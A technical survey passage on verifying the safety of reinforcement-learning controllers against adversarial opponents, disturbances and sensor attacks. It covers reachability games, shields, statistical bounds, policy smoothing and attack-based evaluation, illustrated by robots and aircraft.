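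At a gap of 6 metres, the proof succeeds against the scripted robot with 2 metres to spare. It fails against the free robot, which can reach the crossing point after 3 seconds, while the delivery robot is still in the lane. The recursion gives the same result. The opponent's worst move is always full speed, so the value with k seconds of crossing left is the gap minus 2k. Here k is 4, so the value is 6 − 8 = −2.

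To verify a trained policy π, the analyst replaces the maximum over a with the single action π(s), so that only the opponent optimizes. This calculation gives the −2 for a policy that starts crossing at 6 metres. Keeping the maximum gives the best possible policy, which waits at the edge of the lane until the gap exceeds 8 metres. The waiting robot is in a winning state as long as the second robot cannot leave its lane, even though the trained policy would lose from there. If the full game has no winning action, retraining cannot help, and the engineer has to change the robot, the room or the assumptions.

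The order of max and min determines which player sees the other's move. Here the agent commits to an action and the opponent replies knowing it. Reversing the order would let the agent see the opponent's move first, which could raise the value but never lower it. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) uses the cautious order, in which the agent commits first. It also requires one policy that works against every opponent. Showing only that each opponent can be beaten by some policy would be a much weaker claim, since the agent does not know in advance which opponent it will meet.

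In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give it in a form equivalent to this one:

min { ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over b of ∇V · f(s, a, b), g(s) − V } = 0

Here f is the velocity of the state, and ∇V · f is the rate at which the motion changes the value. The equation requires that at every state and time, the value either equals the current margin or stays constant while both sides play their best. At the end of the horizon, V equals g. If each robot steers only itself, the order of moves makes no difference in continuous time.

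### An intruder that flies straight

The single-decision properties of ACAS Xu restrict individual turn advisories, but they do not rule out a mid-air collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks and the aircraft together never produce a collision.

They worked backwards, as the game recursion does, but their intruder cannot choose its moves. It flies in a straight line at constant speed, and only its starting position, heading and speed vary. The agent's aircraft also keeps a constant speed, follows every advisory immediately and has perfect sensors. A collision here means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

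Bak and Tran divided the set of all such collisions into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the states from which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a starting position beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. To determine the networks' advisories, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the network once per cell. This works for a network of any size or type, but it verifies only a system that rounds its inputs.

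The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the collisions recurred when the researchers replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the agent's aircraft was flying clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π.

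These collisions show that the system is also unsafe against an intruder that is free to manoeuvre, because such an intruder can choose to fly straight. A proof of safety against a straight-flying intruder would not cover one that manoeuvres. Bak and Tran note that a faster intruder that manoeuvres adversarially can defeat the system.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof after restricting the agent's aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases, and it holds only for the rounded system. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the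 analysis to continuous time.

For comparison, the researchers ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they were converging vertically. In 150 million vertically converging encounters, no agent's aircraft was flying faster than 343 feet per second when it collided, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

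### Every place another road user could be

Set-based prediction accounts for the moves other road users could choose but does not require solving a full game. For each moment, the planner computes every position that another road user could occupy under stated limits on speed and acceleration. It accepts a path only if the path avoids all the positions computed for each moment.

Suppose a car ahead travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. After one second, it may be anywhere from 16 to 21.5 metres beyond its present position, and after two seconds, anywhere from 24 to 46 metres. This range grows with the square of the time, from 5.5 metres to 22, and within a few seconds it can cover the road ahead.

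An agent that must avoid such sets for a long time might not move at all. One remedy is to verify only a short plan that ends in a safe state. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the safety component computes the agent's intended trajectory and a failsafe trajectory to a safe state, such as a complete stop, at every time step. If verification fails, the robot follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed. Since the robot starts in a safe state and always has a verified way back to one, it stays safe indefinitely. Each of the agent's actions lasts several time steps, and checking at every step is less restrictive than checking once per action.

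The method treats a stopped robot as safe, following an industrial robot standard, so its guarantee does not rule out the second robot driving into the stopped one.

Tighter limits on what the opponent can do also let the agent be less cautious. A speed limiter that holds the second robot to 1.2 metres per second would cut the required gap in the lane example from 8 metres to 4.8. A planner can also assume that other drivers obey traffic rules, but then the proof doesn't cover drivers who break them.

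A third remedy is to give the agent more options. If the delivery robot could reverse, it could enter the lane at a gap of 6 metres. If the second robot then rushed at it, the gap after one second would still be 4 metres. Backing out would take another second, in which the second robot could cover at most 2 metres. A game solution accounts for this option because the agent can respond at every step, whereas a check of one fixed plan rejects the crossing.

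### From grids to learned opponents

The standard way to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation is to store V at every point of a grid. Hsu and colleagues did this for a small simulated race car with five state variables: two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The grid had 91 million points, about 39 per variable, and took up 0.7 gigabytes. At the same resolution, a sixth variable would require 27 gigabytes and a seventh about a terabyte. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables.

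ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks. A critic estimates V, a safety policy learns to prevent crashes, and a disturbance policy learns to cause them by pushing the car within fixed limits. The method updates the safety policy less often than the other two networks, so that the disturbance policy has time to adapt to it. It also keeps training the safety policy against the most successful earlier disturbance policies, because a safety policy trained against only the latest one may overfit to it.

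For the five-variable car, which could also be solved on a grid, the learned safety policy failed against the grid's worst-case disturbance from 10.4% of the states in which a safe policy exists. The learned opponent also missed some failures. In 12% of the states where the safety policy fails in the true worst case, the policy wrongly appeared safe in a simulated match against the learned opponent.

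Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned safety policy only as a suggestion. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, their filter simulates that action followed by the safety policy, without disturbance. It then computes zonotopes that contain every deviation the allowed disturbances could cause while the car tries to follow this path. If no zonotope touches an obstacle and the necessary steering stays within the car's limits, the car takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed.

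They prove that if the check succeeds at the start, the car stays safe for at least one step longer than the horizon, and each later success renews the guarantee. If the plan must also end in a region where the car can remain under any disturbance, the guarantee has no time limit. The proof does not depend on how well the networks learned. A poor safety policy fails the check more often, which makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

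The table compares four filters on 395 starting states from which the unfiltered task policy crashes and the learned safety policy doesn't. The disturbance came from the grid solution.

| What the filter checks | Safe runs | Proven |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's estimate | 94% | no |
| Critic's estimate above 0.05 | 100% | no |
| One simulated match with the learned opponent | 99% | no |
| All allowed disturbances over 50 steps | 100% | yes, under the theorem's assumptions |

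One of those assumptions is a bound on the error from treating the car's motion as linear around the path. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance limits by 5% to account for this error. This margin is a rule of thumb unless someone proves that 5% always covers the error.

For a walking robot, the zonotopes make the filter too cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates a single match between the robot and a learned adversary that pushes it. The robot takes the proposed action and then follows its learned safety policy. If it reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter accepts the action. The model has 36 state variables, so a grid like the race car's would need about 10⁵⁷ points.

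They trained with pushes of up to 50 newtons. They then tested a four-legged robot, the Ghost Robotics S40, by tugging it with a rope and sending it over irregular ground that the training had not included.

| Control | Tugging runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Irregular-ground runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Filter based on the critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
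| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

In the gameplay filter's three failed runs, the peak force was at least 52.7 newtons, so it had no recorded falls within the force limit used in training. The critic's filter failed at 40 newtons. The added safety slowed the robot, with successful runs over irregular ground averaging 41 seconds with the gameplay filter and 16 seconds without any filter. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs and the robot's built-in controller did so in 7 of 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

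These are test results, and the method has no proof for the real robot. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the correct principle that a strategy which beats the strongest opponent beats all others. But nobody has shown that the learned adversary is the strongest opponent, and on the race car, where Hsu and colleagues could check, it was not. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges, but only locally, so training could still settle on an opponent that misses stronger attacks.

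Safety policies trained against the learned adversary nevertheless withstood pulls of between 100 and 150 newtons, depending on the direction, while a policy trained with random disturbances withstood between 43 and 72. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the chance of hitting the worst combination at random shrinks exponentially as the number of disturbance variables grows.

### Estimation error as an opponent

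Hamilton–Jacobi analysis normally assumes that the agent knows the true state. Dropping this assumption for the best possible policy changes the game fundamentally, because the agent would have to act on what it can infer from its observations. Lin and colleagues leave that problem open and solve an easier one. They fix the policy and let an adversary choose the estimation error e, within bounds, at every moment. The agent's maximum disappears from the equation, and the opponent's part becomes

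min over e and b of ∇V · f(s, π(s + e), b)

where b covers physical disturbances. For a simple policy, they compute this minimum exactly. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds the actions that the network could take for any allowed error. The opponent then picks the worst action in that range, which may include actions that no error would produce. The result is cautious but sound, as long as the grid solution itself is accurate.

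In Lin and colleagues' first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on test images and proved safety for error bounds that cover up to 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7%, the original steering controller was no longer safe, but they used the same analysis to find other settings of its two parameters that were safe.

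The 99.68% figure applies to individual images and is not the probability that the aircraft stays safe. If the aircraft took one image per second and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error outside the bounds in 20 seconds would be about 6%. One such error would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply.

The second case study is a lunar rover that navigates in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which uses energy. For each state, the analysis gives the longest time the rover can safely drive without light, and Lin and colleagues turned these times into a rule for switching the lights on. They also tried to find the unsafe states by simulating 10,000 trajectories with random errors from every grid point. The simulations missed many states from which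 the worst errors lead to a collision.

They compared their method with NNV, a tool that pushes sets of states through the system. They used both to compute the states from which a rover could hit an obstacle, given the same neural policy and error bounds. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because the wrapping effect compounds at every step. The grid method avoids this effect because it stores no sets. A correctly computed enclosure is valid at any resolution, but the grid method's numerical error vanishes only as the grid becomes finer, so a strict proof from the grid would also need a bound on that error.

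### Shields synthesized from games

The solution of a safety game can also control the agent at run time. In any state, an action is safe if every reply leads to a state with positive value:

min over b of V(f(s, a, b)) > 0

A shield lets such actions through and replaces all others. Manganaris and colleagues trace this method to reactive synthesis, which automatically produces programs that must respond correctly to a stream of inputs.

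*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes the type of shield that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning in 2018. An engineer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, for instance "always no collision", and divides the variables into those set by the environment and those set by the agent. The synthesis algorithm treats the environment as the opponent and looks for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. If the agent proposes an action that the strategy doesn't allow, the shield replaces it with one that it does.

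The main advantage of a synthesized shield over simpler rules is that it checks several moves ahead. The modified Q-learning agent in the grid-world experiment avoided only the adversary's current cell. A shield also rejects a move into a dead end that the adversary could close two steps later.

An agent may have no action that is safe against a worst-case opponent. A probabilistic shield therefore uses a model of how the opponent usually moves. For each action, it computes the probability that the agent stays safe for a given number of steps afterward, and it blocks actions whose probability is below a threshold. Jansen and colleagues tested shields of this kind in the arcade game Pac-Man, with the ghosts as opponents. An engineer can set the threshold relative to the best available action. If three moves offer survival probabilities of 95%, 90% and 40%, a threshold at nine-tenths of the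 best allows the first two. If the best move offers only 30%, the shield still allows it. The agent therefore always has an allowed move, but the risks accumulate. If each of 100 independent decisions carries a 1% risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision is 63%.

An ordinary shield must check every decision, including the many that are already safe. Corsi and colleagues measured how much this slows agents on a navigation task. They trained more than 250 agents and chose the five best, none of which had collided in 100 test runs. A verifier still found inputs for which each of the five acted unsafely, and in further tests without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. With the shield, there were no collisions. The shield changed between 5% and 11% of the actions and made the agents take 31 to 40 times as long to decide. An agent that normally decides in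 1 millisecond would need up to 40 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 8 centimetres.

Verification-guided shielding removes most of these checks. A sampling method first divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that don't. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, then tries to prove that the policy acts safely throughout each apparently safe region, and moves any region with a counterexample to the unsafe group. At run time, the shield runs only when the current input falls in the unsafe group. This group contained about 60,000 regions on average, and searching them could take too long, so Corsi and colleagues merge neighbouring regions into larger ones. The larger regions include some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, which adds time but doesn't reduce safety. The researchers report a large reduction in running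 time with the same guarantee. The division is valid only for the policy that Marabou checked, so further training requires a new proof.

Shielding is harder when several agents share a space. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor and each shield treats the other robot as a worst-case opponent, both may stop for good. They may collide if each shield instead relies on the other robot giving way. A joint shield avoids this by checking all the robots' actions together, but four robots with five actions each already have 625 combinations, and the number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of robots. Engineers can divide the space into zones with one shield each, though the shields then need a common rule for robots that cross between zones.

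Papers from 2025 and 2026 loosen other restrictions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds adaptive shields from proofs with open parameters. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) obtains barrier functions through adversarial reinforcement learning, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots behind a safety filter so that opponents find little to exploit. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds its shield from data collected while the agent learns. It uses one set of data to enlarge the shield's protected region and a separate set to certify that region, so the same lucky sample cannot do both.

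### Can a shield make any policy safe?

A shield works with any policy, because it checks the proposed action regardless of how the policy chose it. But adding a shield makes a policy safe only if much else is also right, as the lane example shows.

Suppose the engineer built the shield assuming that the second robot drives at 1 metre per second. The shield allows the crossing at a gap of 6 metres, but the robots collide if the second one accelerates to 2 metres per second. A probabilistic shield has the same weakness if the opponent learns to behave differently from the shield's model of it.

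The shield also depends on an accurate measurement of the state. If it correctly requires a gap of more than 8 metres but the range sensor can read half a metre too high, it may allow a crossing at a reading of 8.3 metres when the true gap is 7.8. Requiring a reading above 8.5 metres prevents this as long as the error stays within half a metre. Nguyen and colleagues also assume an accurate state estimate, and propose covering moderate errors by enlarging the set of failures and the disturbance limits. Neither solution protects against an attacker who can shift the reading by more than the allowance, and if the policy and the shield share a sensor, the attacker can corrupt the input to both.

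Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, the shield can only work if a safe action exists. If somebody switches it on when the delivery robot has just entered the lane with a gap of 6 metres, neither stopping nor continuing is safe, and the robot cannot reverse. The guarantee therefore holds only if the shield starts in a winning state and stays active. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, the algorithm ends or resets the run when the agent is outside the protected region, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot in the middle of a lane.

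Even when all three requirements hold, a second robot that parks 7 metres from the crossing point can keep the delivery robot waiting forever. To guarantee arrival as well, an engineer has to make a further assumption about the opponent, such as that it eventually moves away.

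## Statistical guarantees from sampled runs and added noise

Reachable sets, certificate functions and games all require a model of how the robots move. Without one, an engineer can still run the delivery robot many times and count the collisions. The count supports a guarantee about future runs if they resemble the test runs. Adding random noise to the robot's readings can extend that guarantee to runs in which an attacker alters the readings.

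### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the robot completes n independent runs without a collision. If its true collision rate is ε, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

The right-hand side equals δ when ε = ln(1/δ)/n. A robot with a higher collision rate than that has less than a δ chance of a clean record, so the engineer can state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

ε ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

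For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so 3,000 runs without a collision bound the collision rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A single collision in those runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The 95% confidence level applies to the test, not to any particular robot that passes it. If a company tests 1,000 robots that all collide slightly more often than once in 1,000 runs, about 50 of them will pass. The same problem arises when an engineer keeps retraining a policy until one version passes. To allow for 20 attempts, the engineer can divide δ by 20. With 3,000 clean runs, this doubles the bound on the collision rate to 0.2%.

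The bound also fails if the runs depend on each other. Suppose the engineer makes 100 runs in each of 30 rooms, and the room's layout alone determines whether the robot crashes. The engineer then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound for a new room is 9.5%.

A change in the environment after the tests can also raise the collision rate. If no situation becomes more than ten times as likely, the rate can rise at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. No such limit applies to situations that could not occur in the tests, such as a ramp in a building that used to be flat.

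An adversary that reacts to the agent does the most damage. Suppose the delivery robot crashes only if the second robot enters the doorway at a particular moment, which happens by chance in 0.05% of runs. An adversary that watches the delivery robot can enter at that moment every time.

### Fitting a safe region to sampled runs

Reachability analysis uses equations to compute a region that the system stays inside. An engineer may want to learn such a region from sampled runs instead. Suppose the cart whose policy pushes it back towards the centre of its track faces random disturbances with an unknown distribution. In 1,000 runs of ten steps, the cart never gets more than 0.32 metres from the centre, so the engineer draws the boundary there. All 1,000 runs lie inside this region because the engineer fitted it to them, so it would be circular to count them as successes.

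The scenario approach corrects for the fitting. It treats each run as a scenario and solves an optimization problem, here finding the smallest region, subject to the requirement that every sampled scenario lies inside. A region with more adjustable parameters can follow the accidents of the sample more closely, so its guarantee is weaker. For convex problems with d parameters and N scenarios, the probability of a new scenario falling outside is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

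Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

where i runs from 0 to d − 1 and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With one parameter, the sum is just (1 − ε)^N, which gives the zero-failure bound again. The engineer can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.69% of future runs leave the cart's region. A rectangle in two dimensions has four parameters, and the same number of runs would bound its violations at about 1.3%. The engineer can also discard a few extreme runs to get a smaller region, in exchange for a larger ε.

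Reachability analysis gave a limit of 0.46 metres for this cart after ten steps. This limit is larger because it covers a run in which every push goes the same way at full strength, which an attacker would choose but random pushes almost never produce.

### Probably approximately safe policies

A policy is "probably approximately safe" if, with stated confidence, its violation rate stays below a stated level. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses the scenario approach to obtain such guarantees for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking with a four-legged robot (Ant). The policies act on images. A second network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and two linear barrier functions of these numbers define a strict safe region and a looser one. States between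 the two boundaries are of uncertain safety, so a second phase of training starts from situations that tend to lead to them.

They sampled 1,000 runs and set δ to 0.001, for 99.9% confidence. The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the violation rate, with the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Training | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | first phase | 21% to 48% | 0.80 |
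| CartPole | second phase, ordinary training | 21% to 43% | 0.91 |
| CartPole | second phase, from doubtful states | 10% to 15% | 0.96 |
| Ant | first phase | 11% to 41% | 0.62 |
| Ant | second phase, ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 0.81 |
| Ant | second phase, from doubtful states | 9% to 18% | 0.94 |

Training from doubtful states narrowed the bounds considerably. The best result holds with high confidence but still allows a violation in 15% of runs, which is too high a rate for deployment.

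The figures in the table also need to be recomputed from the theorem before anyone relies on them, because Prashant and Easwaran used a simpler formula instead. With one parameter and no observed violation, that formula gives a violation rate of exactly zero, however few runs there are. In the same case, the theorem gives 0.69% for 1,000 runs.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the sampled runs represent the runs in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption "trivial", but an attacker or a worn motor would violate it.

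Sampling works the same way for stochastic policies, because each run already includes the policy's random choices. Most verifiers, however, require a deterministic policy and a known model of the environment. *RAVE*, by Guo, Lee and colleagues, extends such verifiers with two approximations so that they can handle stochastic policies in environments with unknown dynamics. The paper reports a safety guarantee at run time and tests on three reinforcement-learning tasks in which the agents maintained their performance.

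### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each run a score instead of a pass or fail. The score might be the distance between where a network predicted the second robot would be and where it actually went. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, a new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The probability that its score is no higher than the l-th smallest of the first n is therefore at least

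l / (n + 1)

Suppose that in 99 test runs the 95th smallest prediction error is 0.4 metres. A circle with a radius of 0.4 metres around the next prediction then contains the second robot with probability at least 95%. This circle is a learned reachable set, and the guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, because larger errors produce a larger circle.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, applied the method to neural controllers that steer a simulated car past three obstacles to a target. They trained the controllers to follow a precomputed route instead of using reinforcement learning, but the test would be the same for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A run's score adds up how far the car strays outside a series of safe boxes along the route and how far it misses the target. A score of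 zero means the car stayed safe and reached the target.

For each of three routes, they simulated 1,000 runs with random starting positions and random disturbances up to three times as large as the task's stated limits. Every run scored zero, so the 1,000th smallest score is zero, and the next run also scores zero with probability at least 1,000/1,001, which they report as 99.9%.

That probability is an average over both the random test runs and the next run. A controller that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 14% chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure, and it would then still be certified at 99.9%. The zero-failure bound is appropriate for a statement about the particular controller that passed. It shows with 95% confidence that the controller's failure rate is at most 0.3%.

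Xu and colleagues chose sampling because they consider exhaustive reachability tools impractical over many time steps. But their car has only three state variables, and three tools in the 2026 competition verified a four-variable unicycle over ten seconds of motion. So an exhaustive proof may have been possible for this car, and it would also have covered disturbances chosen by an attacker.

### Noise as a defence against an attacker

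A bound from ordinary test runs gives no protection against somebody who tampers with the sensors. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extend the bound to such an attacker by adding noise to every observation, both in testing and in deployment. If oₜ is the true observation at step t, cₜ the attacker's change and zₜ the noise, the agent takes the action

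π(oₜ + cₜ + zₜ)

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every component. The attacker may see everything that has happened so far and choose each change accordingly, but has a total budget B for the episode:

√(‖c₀‖² + ‖c₁‖² + ‖c₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker can use the whole budget at one critical moment or spread it out. Over 100 steps, a budget of σ allows a change of σ/10 at every step.

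Now take any outcome that an observer could answer with yes or no at the end of an episode. If it occurs with probability at least p when there is noise but no attack, then under any attack within the budget it still occurs with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the delivery robot makes 3,000 noisy runs without a collision, p is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. For an attacker with a budget of σ, the formula then gives 98.2%, so at most 1.8% of attacked runs end in a collision. This limit rises to 14% for a budget of 2σ and 46% for 3σ.

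Without noise, a tiny change to a reading could switch the policy's action every time. Adding noise gives the policy a spread of readings, and a small shift of the whole spread changes the probability of each outcome only slightly. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the same p, but it makes the robot's task harder, which lowers p.

### Why the proof for images does not carry over

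The formula comes from image classification, where the proof compares two distributions of noisy images, one centred on the original image and the other on the attacker's version. Both are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so only the distance between their centres matters. The attack does the most damage to a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift between the centres, and calculating the damage in that case gives the formula.

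During an episode, an attacker can learn from the agent's behaviour. If the first noisy reading makes the delivery robot swerve left, the attacker can infer something about the noise and push the next reading left, or right if the robot swerved right. A plot of the two noisy readings over many episodes would then show a cloud whose halves have moved in different directions. The proof for images no longer applies because this cloud is not a shifted copy of the original.

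Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula holds anyway. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing changes at random. Working backward from the end of the episode, they then merge the attacker's last two changes into a single earlier one that uses the same budget. Because the noise is equally strong in all directions, only the size of a change affects the worst case, so merging leaves the worst-case probability unchanged. Repeating this moves the entire budget into one number in the first observation. The problem then reduces to comparing two shifted bell curves, as in the image proof.

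They also construct a one-step game in which the attacker achieves exactly the worst case, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the agent or the environment.

### Results on Cartpole and Pong

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues certified average reward instead of a single outcome. They played 10,000 noisy episodes of each task and, at 95% confidence, bounded the probability of reaching each level of reward. They then used the formula to reduce these probabilities and added up the results to get a lower bound on the average reward under attack.

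In Cartpole, the agent sees four measurements of a cart and its pole from each of the last five frames. In Pong, it sees 84-by-84-pixel images, and the researchers used a version that ends when either player scores, typically after about 100 steps. On both tasks, the certified reward at some attack budgets was higher than the average reward an undefended agent earned under attack. The certified reward holds for every attack within the budget, but the undefended agent faced only one kind of attack, so a stronger one could only have widened the gap.

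The method failed on a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals. The formula must allow for environments where one early change ruins everything that follows, but rounds of Pong are nearly independent of each other. An attacker needs five times the budget to attack 25 rounds as strongly as one, and keeping the same guarantee would require five times the noise in every image, which is too much for the agent to play. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short episodes.

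### CROP and later extensions

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the attacker to a change of at most ε at every step. It certifies three things for agents that choose among a fixed list of actions.

For a single state, they average the agent's estimated value of each action over many noisy copies of the observation. The averages change slowly as the observation changes, so the best action stays the best within a radius of

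r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6, the radius is 0.29σ. This is a single-decision guarantee, obtained by sampling instead of bound propagation.

CROP bounds the average and the percentiles of the reward for a whole episode. An attacker who changes each of H observations by ε uses a total budget of ε√H. If ε is σ/10 and the episode has 100 steps, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward in noisy runs without an attack. At 400 steps, the guarantee drops to the 2nd percentile. CROP defines these bounds for a fixed sequence of changes, but the theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile bound for an attacker who adapts.

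CROP's third guarantee is a lower bound on the reward in an environment without randomness. To compute it, CROP uses the radii to list every action the attacker could induce in each state, then searches the tree of possible episodes. TASC builds a similar tree for driving agents, but uses a neural-network verifier to find the actions.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to agents from nine training methods on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, on CartPole and on a motorway simulator. The results were much stronger on Freeway than on Pong, where the lowest possible reward was above zero only for small attacks. No training method was best on both games. Some agents earned the same reward under attack but had very different certificates, so an engineer could not have ranked them by attack tests alone.

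Adding noise can also lower an agent's rewards without making it much more robust. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that earlier smoothed agents, including those of Kumar and Wu, earned notably low rewards without an attack and did little or no better than unsmoothed agents under attack. It proposes two new training algorithms, S-DQN and S-PPO, and reports that they improve results both with and without an attack. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train agents to widen the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which enlarges the certified radius. Doing this directly made the agents overestimate future rewards, so a second network learns the values in the ordinary way and the main network learns to imitate its choices. For agents with a fixed list of actions, they report certified average rewards up to twice those of earlier training methods.

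With several agents, an attacker can target the weakest. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore computes a radius for each agent's action and uses the smallest as the team's radius. This radius covers changes to what the agents observe. It doesn't cover a moving adversary that drives differently from the one in the test runs, however much noise is added to the observations, because that adversary changes the true state of the world without using any of the attacker's budget for altering observations.

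### Reward and collisions

A bound on average reward limits collisions only weakly unless the reward penalizes them heavily. Suppose a successful crossing earns 100 points, and the certificate guarantees an average of at least 80 under attack. If a collision scores −1,000 points, the robot can collide in at most 1.8% of runs, since a higher rate would pull the average below 80. If a collision ends the run with zero points, the robot could collide in up to 20% of runs. If the robot can hit the second robot and still collect its 100 points, it could collide in every run without violating the guarantee.

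The theorem by Kumar and colleagues doesn't require this indirect step. An engineer can certify "no collision during the episode" directly because it is a yes-or-no outcome, as in the example of the 3,000 noisy runs. The published experiments on Cartpole and Pong certify reward because those benchmarks measure reward.

### Sampling instead of equations

Statistical guarantees cover agents that exhaustive proofs cannot handle, including large networks that act on images, policies with memory, and robots whose dynamics nobody can write down. The zero-failure bound requires 3,000 runs without a failure to establish a failure rate of at most 0.1%, whether the robot has four state variables or four hundred. A lower rate requires more runs, and no number of runs can bring the bound to zero, whereas an exhaustive proof can.

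A statistical guarantee assumes that the sampled runs represent the conditions the agent will face, rather than that the equations describe the system accurately. Policy smoothing relaxes this assumption by allowing the observations to change within a fixed budget, but the environment and any opponents must still behave as they did in the tests.

Sampling removes the assumption about the dynamics only if the runs take place on the real machine. Xu et al. and Prashant and Easwaran both sampled from simulators, so their guarantees carry over to a real car or robot only if the simulator is also accurate. For the delivery robot, 3,000 real crossings of 30 seconds each would take 25 hours.

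## Attack experiments on adversarial training, robust learning and detection

Most of the evidence for adversarial training, robust learning and adversarial detection comes from attack experiments. Researchers train an agent, use an optimization algorithm to search for the disturbances that hurt it most, and report its reward or its failures under the worst ones they find. They search because random test runs rarely contain the worst disturbance.

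### What an attack can prove

Let J(d) be the agent's return under the disturbance sequence d. If an attack finds a particular sequence d* in the disturbance set D, then

min over d ∈ D of J(d) ≤ J(d*)

An agent's score under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case score, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound. A certificate gives a lower bound on the same worst-case score. A single successful attack disproves a claimed safety property, but no number of failed attacks can prove it.

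The simplest attack on observations is the fast gradient sign method. It works out how the margin m of the agent's chosen action over the alternatives depends on each reading, then shifts every reading by the full allowance ε in the direction that shrinks the margin:

o′ = o − ε · sign(∇m(o))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and stays within the allowance. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for such experiments, credits Huang and colleagues (2017) with the first systematic demonstration that small perturbations can mislead reinforcement-learning policies.

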